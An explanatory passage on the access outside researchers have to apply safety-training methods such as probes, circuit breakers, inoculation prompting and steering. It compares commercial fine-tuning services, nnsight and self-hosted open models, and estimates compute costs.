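Nanda wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Nanda considered the uses described there experimental, and thought misuse probes were the only important use of internals that anyone had demonstrated. It would be very surprising, Nanda added, if leading developers trained their main models with internals in the near future. Companies don't publish everything they do, so some may have tried these methods privately.

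Data-only methods face fewer obstacles, but some are easier to adopt than others. The founder of a startup that builds reinforcement learning tasks told Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build, the founder said, whereas "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix." More developers may therefore adopt a set of finished answers than a grader.

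### What outsiders can do now

Commercial fine-tuning services give developers much less access to the training loop and the model's internals than these methods need. The most useful option depends on whether a researcher wants to change the loss, read activations or alter the whole training step.

| Route | What the researcher can supply | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuning | Examples, preference pairs and graders | BCT, inoculation prompting, DPO |
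| Tinker and Fireworks AI | Training data and a loss on output probabilities | New preference losses, training that makes chosen answers less likely |
| Models hosted for research through nnsight | Code that reads or changes activations | Fitting probes, generating answers under steering |
| An open model on rented or owned processors | Any training code | Every method described here |

OpenAI's route closes to new jobs on January 6, 2027. Custom losses on Tinker and Fireworks AI can't read activations, which rules out circuit breakers, ACT and a probe in the loss. Preventative steering and gradient routing won't work on these services either, because they change the forward pass or the gradients inside the network.

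nnsight is a software library that can run a researcher's code on models hosted by an academic laboratory. It is useful for work that comes before or after training, such as computing a steering vector or testing whether a probe still works. Goodfire has also announced a private beta of Silico, its platform for training language models.

An outsider who wants full control needs an open model, but not a large budget. Sheshadri and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on a single A100 or H100 processor, and every training run took less than 12 hours. At about $5 an hour, the rate implied by the MixAT figures, a 12-hour run costs about $60. That is enough to test a method on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not to test the code for a model split across many chips. The developer would have to write and check that code on its own system.
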